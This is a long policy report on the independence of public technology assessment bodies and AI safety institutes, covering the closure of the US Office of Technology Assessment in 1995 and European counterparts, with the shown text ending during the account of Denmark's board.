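# National AI safety institutes and the independence record of technology assessment bodies

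## Technology assessment, AI safety institutes and what independence means

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the government's options, intended to inform public decisions. The United States and several European countries have set up public bodies for this work since the 1970s. AI safety institutes are newer public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States founded the first in 2023, and Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union followed with their own institutes or offices.

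Staff in both kinds of body sometimes reach findings that a minister, party or company would prefer not to see published. Some of the older bodies lost their budgets or their freedom of action, while others have lasted for decades.

### What the two kinds of body do

The best-known technology assessment body was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created for its own use through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. A committee chairman, the Office's board of legislators, or its director in consultation with that board could start a study. The staff identified a technology's probable good and bad effects, traced causes where they could, worked out alternative ways for government to reach the same goal, and compared the effects of each. They sent their findings to the committee. In 1979, the Office published a study of nuclear war that examined four hypothetical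 attacks, from a strike on a single city to one on a wide range of military and economic targets. Such a report lays out consequences and options and leaves the decision to elected members. Assessment had a wider purpose than warning. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an article in Resources about the then new Act, called technology assessment a throttle as well as a brake, since some useful technologies never arrive without public help.

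An AI safety institute works more like a laboratory. Its staff get access to a model, often before the developer releases it (pre-deployment testing). They test whether it can do tasks that could cause harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer systems, and they try to get past its safeguards. The results go to the developer and the government, and some are made public. The UK institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute and called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, published some of its findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), that report documented that leading models can complete cyber-security tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience. The US institute was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),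 and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The older technology assessment bodies write policy studies for legislators, while the newer AI institutes run technical tests for ministers and companies. Congress forbade the OTA to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", and an AI institute is close to being a test facility. An OTA analyst could do much of the job from documents, outside experts and the files of federal departments. A tester at an AI institute needs the product itself, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that outside testing will require structured access to a company's model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

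### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is protection written into law or a binding agreement, such as a fixed term for the head or a right to publish. Actual independence means that, in practice, a body chooses its work, reaches its findings and publishes them without interference. Political scientists have studied regulators, such as the agencies that supervise banks, telecoms and energy, and found that formal independence generally does not guarantee actual independence.

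Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, measure formal independence by checking statutes for how long an agency's head serves, who can dismiss the head, who can overturn the agency's decisions, and where its budget comes from. They measure actual independence by conduct, such as how often staff move between the agency and politics or industry, and how partisan the appointments are. They also stress that an agency can lose its independence either to politicians or to the firms it oversees, and a statute may protect against only one of these.

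In a comparison of 16 European regulators' independence from politicians, the formal score accounts for about 5% of the variation in actual independence, and the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, is more independent than its statute would suggest. Sweden's financial regulator has strong protections on paper that do not seem to translate into practice. Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), the underlying research, concludes that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

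*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) covers 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries and traces the careers of 321 chief executives. Its proxy for actual independence combines the share of government changes followed by a new agency head within six months with the average turnover rate of agency heads. Formal and actual independence have almost no raw correlation (0.03). But formal independence does have an effect after controlling for the rule of law in each country and the number of political actors who must agree before an agency can be punished. Hanretty and Koop call this effect "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence is associated with a gain of around 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. A comparable increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom,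 has a much larger effect.

That result has two limitations. Turnover cannot show deference, so a head who keeps the job for fifteen years by avoiding all conflict looks independent on this measure. Hanretty and Koop checked their longest-serving heads and found little sign of subservience, which eases this concern somewhat. Also, when they widen the window after a change of government from six months to nine or twelve, the effect of formal independence narrowly misses significance at the 10% level. The safest reading is probably that legal independence helps a little and the country's political habits help more.

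Regulators also issue binding orders, which technology assessment bodies and most AI institutes do not. National audit offices are more similar to these bodies, since they investigate and publish but depend on others to act. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and a support body for audit offices, surveyed 50 audit offices about what strengthens and what undermines their independence. Informal factors, such as trust, professional norms and working relations with the legislature, made up 58% of the answers about what strengthens it, and legal factors 42%. Legal factors made up 57% of the answers about what undermines it. These figures reflect the perceptions of offices with an interest in the answer, but they are consistent with the regulator studies. The report extends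 its findings to other independent public bodies under similar pressure.

Independence does not guarantee that a body performs well. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent both formally and in practice but took much of the public blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Four routes by which a body loses independence

Hanretty and Koop define interference broadly, to include threats, inducements and an agency merely considering what politicians would prefer. The last of these matters most here because open orders to change a finding are rare and leave traces. Pressure usually works through something a body needs and someone else controls.

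#### Placement

Placement is where a body sits in the state (legislature, ministry, academy, outside contractor) and to whom it reports. If a body sits inside a ministry, the minister can rewrite its remit, merge it into another office or decline to reappoint its head. Most agency heads, as Hanretty and Koop put it, "tend to jump before they are pushed". They cite press reports on the head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading, whom ministers chose not to reappoint in the years after the 1997 change of government. Some observers thought him not up to the job, while others believed he lost it for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries. A successor could take the episode as a warning without knowing which account is true.

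A change of remit is even less visible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months, from broad AI safety towards narrower national security concerns. Whatever its merits, such a change affects which questions staff ask, and nobody has to suppress answers to the questions left out. The host organisation's other duties also matter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute's parent agency, lists "driving research and development" next to testing and evaluation on its *Super intelligence* page (2017, revised September 2026). People who work for an agency that promotes a technology may come to keep that role in mind when they write about the technology's dangers.

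#### Funding

Whoever approves a body's budget can put pressure on it by threatening to cut, delay or eliminate its funding. The OECD/IDI report draws on a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices. In that survey, 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, one of the departments they audit, and 44% reported interference in the budget process.

In the United States, Congress separates authorisation (the law that creates a body or permits spending on it) from appropriation (the yearly law that provides the money). The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 authorised up to $5 million for the Office of Technology Assessment's first two fiscal years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, which did not oblige Congress to provide any money. Congress closed the Office in 1995 by ending its funding, without repealing the Act. The threat of losing funding can also affect a body's work.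 A director who must defend next year's budget before a hostile committee has a reason to postpone a study that would anger its chairman. The body's work can therefore be distorted by the studies it never starts, even if the reports it publishes are entirely honest.

#### Industry dependence

A body depends on industry when it relies on the companies it assesses for access, staff, money, computing or political support. The companies can withdraw these things, or provide them late and with conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private and non-profit evaluators of AI, describes evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, which set the terms, demand very short turnaround times, and are already in dispute with evaluators over publishing results. A government institute has more standing than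 a private evaluator, but it is in a similar position under a voluntary access agreement, where a company lets the institute test its models without being legally bound to do so. Its staff want access to the next model, so they may soften their findings on the current one even if nobody at the company has read the draft.

Assessment bodies can also depend on companies for information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how, when firms study the effects of their own products, a gap opens between those with privileged access to data and the public. It cites energy companies that did not fully share what they knew about the climate. Careers can create dependence too. More than half of the regulators the OECD examined place no limits on the jobs professional staff take before or after their service, so an examiner may be writing about a future employer.

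An institute cannot do without this contact with industry. In *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025), a note on a neighbouring field, the OECD describes the central problem as legitimate engagement having real benefits but being hard to tell from undue influence. Contact does not always lead to capture. In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher found mixed evidence for European regulators. Their senior staff had relatively little career overlap with business, and in some countries regulators and businesses fought each other in court.

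#### Partisan exposure

Partisan exposure is the risk that a new government or majority will cut, redirect or silence a body because it is identified with the other side. The election winners may dislike the body more for who founded it than for its findings. Hanretty and Koop give the example of Greece, where the entire board of the financial markets regulator was replaced when a new government took office after the March 2004 election.

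Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, sets out the argument that governments place agencies outside their own control partly because they fear that a successor coalition will undo their choices. How well this works is disputed. Thatcher found European agencies considerably insulated from party politics, whereas Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe national politicians politicising such agencies after creating them. According to the OECD/IDI report, attacks on an audit office's credibility often precede attempts to weaken its independence. The threat of political interference also makes findings bland, because staff who expect the other party to win choose subjects that neither side is fighting over and word their conclusions so that nobody can quote them in a campaign.

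These routes can work against each other. Maggetti observed that a regulator controlled by politicians tends to be freer of the industry, because it cannot serve both. That holds as long as the politicians and the industry want different things. When a government's economic plans depend on the success of the companies under assessment, both push the agency in the same direction.

### The checklist

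Other fields have tried to set out what protects the independence of such bodies. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), the international standard for audit offices, has eight principles covering the legal framework, the head's tenure, the mandate, access to information, reporting, publication, follow-up and funding. OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence*, guidance drawn from the experience of more than 80 regulators, also covers staff behaviour. The list below borrows from both. It drops follow-up, because a government can ignore advice without interfering with the body that gives it, and adds a divided board to protect against partisan exposure.

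1. Statutory footing. An act of the legislature lays down the body's existence and duties, so that a minister alone cannot change them.
2. A governing board with more than one master. Its members answer to different parties, chambers or institutions, and no single one of these can steer the body.
3. A head protected from dismissal. A fixed term is a start, but the real test is whether the head can lose the post over a disagreement about policy.
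4. Secure money that does not come from the assessed industry. The budget should survive a bad year in politics.
5. A say over its own agenda. The body can begin a study, or pick a model to test, without waiting for a request.
6. A legal right to information. Those who hold the relevant files, data or models must hand them over when asked.
7. A right to publish. The body decides what appears and when, within narrow exceptions for matters such as national security.
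8. Conflict-of-interest rules and outside review. The rules limit what staff may own and where they may work before and after, and people from outside check the findings.

The fourth item, on funding, departs from the usual indices. Hanretty and Koop, following Gilardi, score an agency as more independent if it lives on fees from the regulated industry than if it lives on government grants, because they measure only independence from politicians. Fees are a problem for a body that must also be independent of the companies, since they make it rely on those companies for money. Their statistical model also gives the source of funding very little weight (0.13, against 1.16 for whether the head has a fixed term). The item stays on the list because interference with audit offices' budgets is so common.

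Each item gets one of three marks. "Secured in law" means that a statute or binding agreement contains the protection, so removing it would require changing or breaking the law. "Present in practice only" means that the body has the protection through custom, internal policy or goodwill, and could lose it without any legal step. This mark covers access to models under a voluntary agreement and publication that a minister could stop but so far has not. "Absent" means that the body does not have the protection.

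The marks do not add up to a score, because nobody has good evidence on how much each item should weigh for bodies of this kind, and one missing protection can undo several others. For example, a guaranteed right to publish is of little use to an office without a budget. A protection that officials routinely ignore still counts as secured in law, as it would for the Swedish financial regulator. Only a body's history shows whether officials respect its protections in practice.

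## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge the government's technical projects on the word of the people proposing them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees far too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In the 1972 debate on the Technology Assessment Act, Representative Chuck Mosher called Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the Office to this complaint. It also cites Peter Blair, who wrote a book about the Office and reports that many people saw its creation as part of a wider effort by Congress to reassert itself against President Nixon.

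The founders were therefore thinking mostly about the executive. They gave the Office good protection against presidents and some against either party acting alone, but almost none against Congress as a whole, which closed it in 1995.

### How the Office worked

The U.S. Congress put a board of its own members in charge of the Office of Technology Assessment. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, three from each party in each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the chambers every two years, and the director sat as a thirteenth, nonvoting member. When every seat was filled, neither party could form a majority without a vote from the other.

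Earlier drafts of the law would have given members of the public seats on the Office's board. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1967 bill gave them all five seats, a 1970 bill seven of thirteen, a 1971 version four of eleven, and the final Act none. Congress instead created an advisory council of ten members of the public and the heads of two congressional agencies. The council reviewed the Office's work only when the board asked it to. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill for the Office as a congressman, later testified that Congress had invented the council in "a hurried effort" to bring in the public and had never properly defined its role.

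The board appointed the director for six years "unless sooner removed by the Board". The Act did not require the board to give a reason for removal, so the fixed term protected a director unless both parties wanted that director gone.

A committee chairman could request a study independently, or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. This let the minority request studies, but through a chairman from the other party. The staff then worked out the scope with contractors and an advisory panel. They relied heavily on outsiders, partly because Congress capped the number of employees at 130 in fiscal 1978 and at 143 from fiscal 1985. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that funded Congress's own agencies, told the House that more than 5,000 outside specialists a year, from universities, the private sector and national laboratories,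 helped with the studies and reviewed the work (Congressional Record, 1995).

Industry therefore took part during studies. Fred Wood, a former staff member, called the participation of organised interest groups one of the "bedrock principles" of the process. He also admitted that it took time, could fall short of a fair balance, and left some people unsatisfied. The Act barred the director and deputy director from other employment and, without the board's approval, from holding a post in any organisation under contract to the Office. It had no matching rule for panel members or contractors. However, the Office did not need companies' goodwill to survive, because Congress funded it.

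The Office also had more power to obtain information than most advisory bodies. Federal departments had to supply what it asked for, and a majority of the board could issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. The Act did not limit these subpoenas to government witnesses, so in principle the board could have compelled a company to hand over its files.

The office's practice of setting out options without recommending one was largely custom. Congress had asked for comparisons of alternatives but had not banned recommendations, and the Act allowed the board to issue one if a majority agreed. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later explained that many members of Congress did not want to be told what to do and preferred a trustworthy list of options with the pros and cons of each. The National Academies, the chartered scientific bodies that also advise government, by contrast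 generally tried to bring experts to a single recommendation.

The requesting committee always received the findings. The Act also allowed the Office to publish them, unless secrecy laws forbade it. The board, which elected politicians controlled, could choose to withhold findings from publication under the exemptions in the freedom of information law.

### The Kennedy charge and the turn to neutrality

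Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired the board in its first years, and critics soon accused the Office of working for him. In his 1980 book *Fat City*, the journalist Donald Lambro claimed that many of the studies dealt with Kennedy's particular concerns and always agreed with his views. Lambro also called the work duplicative and often shoddy.

Some of the doubts came from Kennedy's own party. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Office's budget, said that colleagues' repeated questions had made him wonder whether Congress needed it. He passed on complaints that its studies were mediocre, repeated other agencies' work, and mostly sat unused in a warehouse. He also raised allegations that many of its contracts had run over time or over budget. The Office replied that most of the overruns happened because the scope of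 a study changed after work had begun.

The second director, Russell Peterson, left after a short term. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), Congress disliked the direction in which he was taking the Office. His successor, John Gibbons, stayed until 1993 and responded to the charge of partisanship by keeping the Office out of controversy. The Office gave up much of its original ambition to assess where technology was heading and became more of a supplier of information to committees. By 1991, a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks of different political leanings, found that members of both parties considered the Office highly credible. The project attributed this largely to "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

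Even a perfectly neutral staff that worded its reports carefully could have produced a set of reports that reflected one party's interests, because committee chairmen requested the studies. Democrats controlled the House, and so chaired its committees, throughout the Office's working life until 1995, although Republicans held the Senate from 1981 to 1987. Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, raised the related objection that the Office sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because value judgments go into deciding what a study covers and how to frame it.

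### The missile defence studies

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. The following year, the Office published its first major paper on the subject, by the physicist Ashton Carter. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for national policy. This conclusion challenged the president's central argument, and neutral wording could not have softened it much.

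Experts from the SDI programme's office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons chose three outside analysts to review the paper while its withdrawal was under discussion. They commended Carter's work and told Gibbons not to withdraw the paper, and he did not.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the episode in a 1984 paper on the Office. Its assessment was more mixed than the later quarrel suggests. It praised the Office's role and found its quality controls, as a whole, as careful as those of its sister agencies. But it called the reviewers "unsympathetic to strategic defense" and accused at least one of the Office's divisions of putting the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis. Products that the congressional board had neither requested nor reviewed worried it most. The choice of reviewers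 was a real weakness, since Gibbons had picked them and was also defending the Office. A panel chosen jointly by the board's two parties would have been harder to dismiss.

Secrecy also caused trouble. Heritage charged that Carter's paper had disclosed highly sensitive information. In its later study of the programme, published in 1988, the Office warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The public version omitted the classified part of the study, so outside readers could not check all of the evidence.

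In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, told the Senate that the Office had been "obsessed" with proving the president wrong almost from the moment of his announcement. But Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said in 2016 that the staff had thought it clear that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so".

The Office passed this test of actual independence by publishing an unwelcome finding and not retracting it under pressure. Congress kept funding the Office for another decade. But some Republicans remembered the dispute, and their party later gained control of the budget.

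### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in forty years. Their leaders announced that they intended to abolish the Office, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office's duties. Critics had made very similar objections in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before the Office existed.

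Under the Act, the Speaker of the House appoints the board's six House members, but the House did not formally appoint any in the new Congress, and the senators served as the board until the end. George Brown, a Democrat long associated with the Office, still called Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, the board's chairman. The rule of equal numbers from each party had protected the Office from a partisan board, but the Act did not force the Speaker to fill the seats.

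On 15 June 1995 the House Appropriations Committee sent the House a spending bill for the legislative branch that gave the Office no money. Ron Packard, a California Republican, managed the bill. Fazio offered an amendment to restore $18.62 million. Houghton then proposed a compromise that would continue the Office's work inside the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million taken from the rest of the Library of Congress. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, supported the plan and told the House that it cut 50 of 190 jobs but did not "lose the function".

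The House preferred Houghton's version to Fazio's by 228 votes to 201, and then rejected the amended proposal by 213 to 214. The American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes the uproar that followed. Democrats charged that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democratic members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House voted again the next day.

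Before the new vote, Packard warned that the amendment would take $16.5 million from the Library and prevent it from cataloguing a quarter of its new holdings. He added that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly" opposed it. The House passed it anyway, 220 to 204, as the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows. The Congressional Research Service's history incorrectly states that the amendment did not pass.

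The Senate was less supportive. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, chaired the subcommittee in charge of the bill and was also secretary of the Senate Republican Conference, which had already endorsed abolishing the Office. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, led the effort to save it, with two Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, among his co-sponsors. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), provided $15 million. It also required the Librarian of Congress to plan a merger of the Office with the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditor, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) and the Government Printing Office.

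Late in the debate, Mack complained that the Office had never reported on the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator and one of the largest technical projects Congress had recently considered (Congressional Record, 1995). Hollings replied that committees had to ask for studies, and that the chairmen had favoured the collider and did not want it studied. This slightly overstated the law, since the board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. In practice, though, a director who depended on those chairmen had good reason not to begin a study they wanted to avoid, and the Office then took the blame for the missing report.

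On 20 July the Senate set the Hollings amendment aside by 54 votes to 45. A conference committee of the two chambers then had to choose between the House's $15 million for the Office and the Senate's decision to close it. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) noted that all but one of the likely Republican negotiators seemed opposed to keeping the Office. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), in COSSA's newsletter for social scientists, reported that the committee had agreed by the end of July to close it.

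The House had voted in June to save the Office, but on 6 September it adopted the conference bill, which closed the Office, by 305 votes to 101, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 624*. Members could only accept or reject the bill as a whole, so those who wanted to keep the Office would have had to vote down the entire budget for Congress. Jim Moran, a Virginia Democrat, cited the closure when he opposed the bill in the Congressional Record (1995). President Clinton vetoed the bill in October for unrelated reasons and signed a replacement on 19 November.

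The conference bill set aside $6,115,000 for an "orderly shutdown" of the Office, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The Congressional Research Service reports that the Office actually received $3.6 million for fiscal 1996 and that all funding ended in February 1996. The final law let staff who lost their jobs and found no others stay on the payroll for up to 60 days (CustomsMobile, *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*).

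### What the closure saved, and what it left in place

The Office's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in fiscal 1995, though it peaked in 1992 after adjusting for inflation. The 1995 budget was about 0.9% of the roughly $2.4 billion that Congress spent on the legislative branch that year. Closing the Office provided about a ninth of the $200 million that Congress cut from its own budget for the following year, before subtracting shutdown costs. By Packard's figures, the House version of the bill amounted to only 0.12% of the federal budget.

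Congress left the Technology Assessment Act in force. PolicyRisk's *Title 2, The Congress*, which reproduces a recent release of the United States Code, still includes the Act's provisions. By law, the Office still has a board, a director's post and a right to information from federal departments, but it has no money, staff or board members. A future Congress could revive it with funding in a spending bill and new appointments.

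The Office's closure shows most clearly the difference between authorisation and appropriation. Opponents could close the Office without passing a law to repeal its Act, by leaving it out of a spending bill that Congress had to pass every year anyway. A statute protected the Office from a president or a minister, but not from the legislators who funded it. The same limit applies to the current bills to put the US institute into law.

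### Why Congress closed it

#### Partisan revenge

Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes the Office as "killed off over a political grudge". Some evidence supports this. Helms's speech shows how angry some Republicans were about missile defence, and the party's leaders announced the abolition soon after winning power. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, writes that Republicans opposed bringing the Office back mainly because they believed it was biased. That is evidence about the years after the closure, although the belief probably began earlier.

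Too many Republicans defended the Office for a party-wide grudge to explain its closure. Republicans proposed the House compromise and co-sponsored the Senate one. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, defended the Office and voted to save it. Packard told the House that he knew of its "invaluable service" and called its staff "good, solid professionals". Politicians seldom admit to revenge, though, so his compliments prove little about the leadership's motives.

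#### A symbolic budget cut

Packard called the bill "an important occasion in a symbolic sense". Republicans wanted to cut spending across the federal budget, and he argued that Congress had to start with its own. Dan Miller, a Florida Republican on the subcommittee, said it was important to show the public and other agencies that Congress was doing so. Just before the House debate, the Heritage Foundation's *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill* (Greenberg, 1995) praised the bill for abolishing "unnecessary offices and functions".

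The budget figures support this explanation. Fazio pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than the Office cost, so Congress could have kept the whole Office and still met its target. Abolishing an agency also made a better announcement than trimming several. The bill's other cuts included the Joint Committee on Printing and the subsidised service that flew flags over the Capitol for constituents.

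Symbolism explains why Republicans wanted to close something, but not why they chose the Office of Technology Assessment. They cut the General Accounting Office by 15%, the first step in a planned 25% reduction, but kept it open. The House bill held the budgets of the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office level.

#### Slow reports and duplicated work

The most frequent criticism of the Office, from friends as well as opponents, was probably that it was slow. Participants at a 2018 Georgetown University workshop recalled that the Office's thorough studies and outside review could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Supporters replied that the staff also provided testimony, briefings and short memoranda while the long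 studies were under way.

Slowness is a weak explanation for the closure. Critics had complained about it for years without getting the office closed, and a central argument in 1995 was duplication. Packard said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office "can do the same thing". The Senate Appropriations Committee contradicted him in its report on the same bill. It rejected the House's plan to move the work to the Research Service because OTA and the Service had "quite different" purposes and methods and a merger would harm the Service. If the committee believed that other agencies could do the work, it was odd to reject the only proposal to have them do it. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, added that neither the Research Service nor the Accounting Office had any spare money.

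Slow reports may still have hurt the Office indirectly, because a chairman who has to vote without a report he requested has less reason to defend the Office.

#### Neutrality without strong defenders

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the Office adopted neutrality as a strategy for survival because power in Congress was divided. The Office served hundreds of members who disagreed with each other and could punish it for taking sides, whereas experts who work for a president answer to one person and have reason to adopt his aims.

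The drawback of the strategy was that neither party regarded the Office as an ally. Bimber also observed that the Office's contribution to policy was less formalised than that of its sibling agencies. No law depended on its work, and members could use whichever option they liked from a report without any obligation to the Office.

Minutes after the House voted to save the Office, William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked for an extra $1.1 million for the Congressional Budget Office. A law passed that spring required the Budget Office to estimate the costs that new bills would impose on states and cities, and members could use those estimates to block a bill. Clinger and his supporters argued that the law would fail without the money. Even while pushing to cut Congress's budget, Republicans wanted to spend more on an expert agency because their own legislation depended on it, an argument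 nobody could make for the Office of Technology Assessment.

In the same debate, Clinger wanted to take the money from the American Folklife Center, which had about 12 staff. John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, defended the Center. He admitted that he had once voted against it without knowing what it was, and had returned to his office to a phone call from a constituent who chaired its board. The Office had thousands of expert advisers, but AIP warned in July that the Office needed visible public support and that its budget line could otherwise "fall by the wayside".

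The Office had defenders despite its neutrality, and 220 representatives and 45 senators voted for it. But few of them were willing to reject a whole budget over it, and the leadership controlled the steps after the June vote. It is hard to know what a bolder Office would have achieved. The complaints of the late 1970s suggest that Congress might have closed it sooner, in which case neutrality kept it open for about fifteen more years.

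Bimber's argument seems to best explain why Congress chose this agency, and the wish for a symbolic cut seems to best explain why it acted in 1995. Partisan distrust probably made the leaders more determined to close the agency after they lost the House vote. It is not clear that any of the three would have been enough alone.

### Attempts to bring it back

By the time it closed, the Office had produced about 750 assessments, papers and other publications, and several European parliaments had set up bodies modelled on it. Attempts to restore it began within a few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) lists proposals from 2003 and 2004 to restore the Office's funding or to create a replacement in or under the General Accounting Office. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment to give that agency $30 million for a technology assessment centre.

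In 2018 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed reviving the Office. According to the Congressional Research Service, R Street had to answer objections about cost, the embarrassment of reversing the 1995 decision, and perceived ideological bias. The following year the House included $6 million for the Office in its spending bill, but the final law provided no money for it.

Congress had also commissioned a study of the scientific advice it receives from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit adviser on government. The Academy's panel did not evaluate reviving the Office, on the grounds that Congress had spent almost two decades building up the same work elsewhere. Panel member Michael McCord said that the panel would not call a revival "a terrible idea", but he doubted that Congress would sustain something it had declined to do for 25 years. The House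 Science Committee discussed these choices that December at its hearing *Experts Needed* (2019).

In 2001 Congress told its auditor, the General Accounting Office, to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment, which became a 2002 report on using fingerprints and other biometrics for border security. A Senate committee report for fiscal 2005 limited future assessments to subjects that the leadership of both chambers supported. Congress began regular funding in fiscal 2008, with $2.5 million. From 2002 to 2019 the agency published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

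In January 2019, at Congress's direction, the agency (by then the Government Accountability Office) created a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It started with 49 staff and planned to grow to 70 by the end of the fiscal year and eventually to as many as 140, about the size of the old Office under its staff cap. The new unit also audits federal science programmes and advises committees, so only part of its effort goes into assessment.

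The unit has some protection that the Office lacked, because it belongs to a large agency that Congress needs for other reasons, and closing it alone would mean interfering in that agency's internal organisation. But as of 2020 Congress had given the Accountability Office no statutory authority for technology assessment. The work had rested on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, which a later committee can change without passing a law. Washington Monthly predicted that the unit would grow if committees came to rely on its expertise.

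## Technology assessment bodies in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain

Denmark's Act for its Board of Technology is dated 14 June 1995, the day before the House Appropriations Committee in Washington sent the House a budget with no money for the Office of Technology Assessment. Several European countries had taken up the same task by then, but they organised it differently. Denmark gave its board its own statute, the German parliament hires a research institute, the Netherlands houses its institute at the national academy of sciences, and Britain's office began as a charity outside Parliament. Of the four, only the Danish board has lost its place in the state, despite its Act.

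### Denmark: a statute and a yearly grant

The Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) began in 1986, and a 1995 Act made it a self-governing institution supervised by the research ministry. The board was to follow new technology, assess what it might mean for society and individual citizens, and report the results to parliament, other decision-makers and the public. The Act favoured methods that involved ordinary people directly in the assessments, such as the consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people questions experts and then writes a joint statement.

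Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the Danish Board of Technology, reprints the Act that governed it. On paper, the board looks well protected. The board set its own tasks, and the Danish parliament (the Folketing) and the government could only suggest subjects. The minister appointed all eleven members but could freely choose only four, including the chair. Unions, employers, local authorities, research councils and other organisations nominated the other seven. Members of parliament could not sit on the board.

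The board's weak point was its funding, which parliament set each year in the finance act, where the board had its own line. The grant was cut heavily in 2001, the year Denmark changed government. The board described the effects in Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (dated 2011, evidently a slip for 2012), its reply to the consultation on its own abolition. Mostly because of that cut, the grant was still about 10.4 million kroner, the same as in 1995 without adjusting for inflation. The board had turned to outside contracts to keep its secretariat at a workable size, and in 2011 it signed EU contracts worth 13 million kroner.

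On 15 November 2011 the centre-left government and all the other parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to the research reserve, which the parties allocate jointly. They funded part of the increase by ending the grant to the Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), which was 10.5 million kroner that year (about €1.4 million). This covered about 3.5% of the increase. The next day, in an e-mail to its council of stakeholders, the board passed on a rumour that the negotiators had been told it would survive and lose only its basic grant, with parliament buying services from it instead.

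The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told the parliamentary committee that the decision was no criticism of the board's work. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), he called it a necessary shift of money towards research. The environmental group NOAH reported that the ministry had justified the closure by saying that the board had lately mainly organised conferences in the parliament building. NOAH objected that the board had also run a project in which 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate change before the UN summit in Copenhagen. The two accounts are compatible if the ministry had to find savings and chose the body it thought it needed least.

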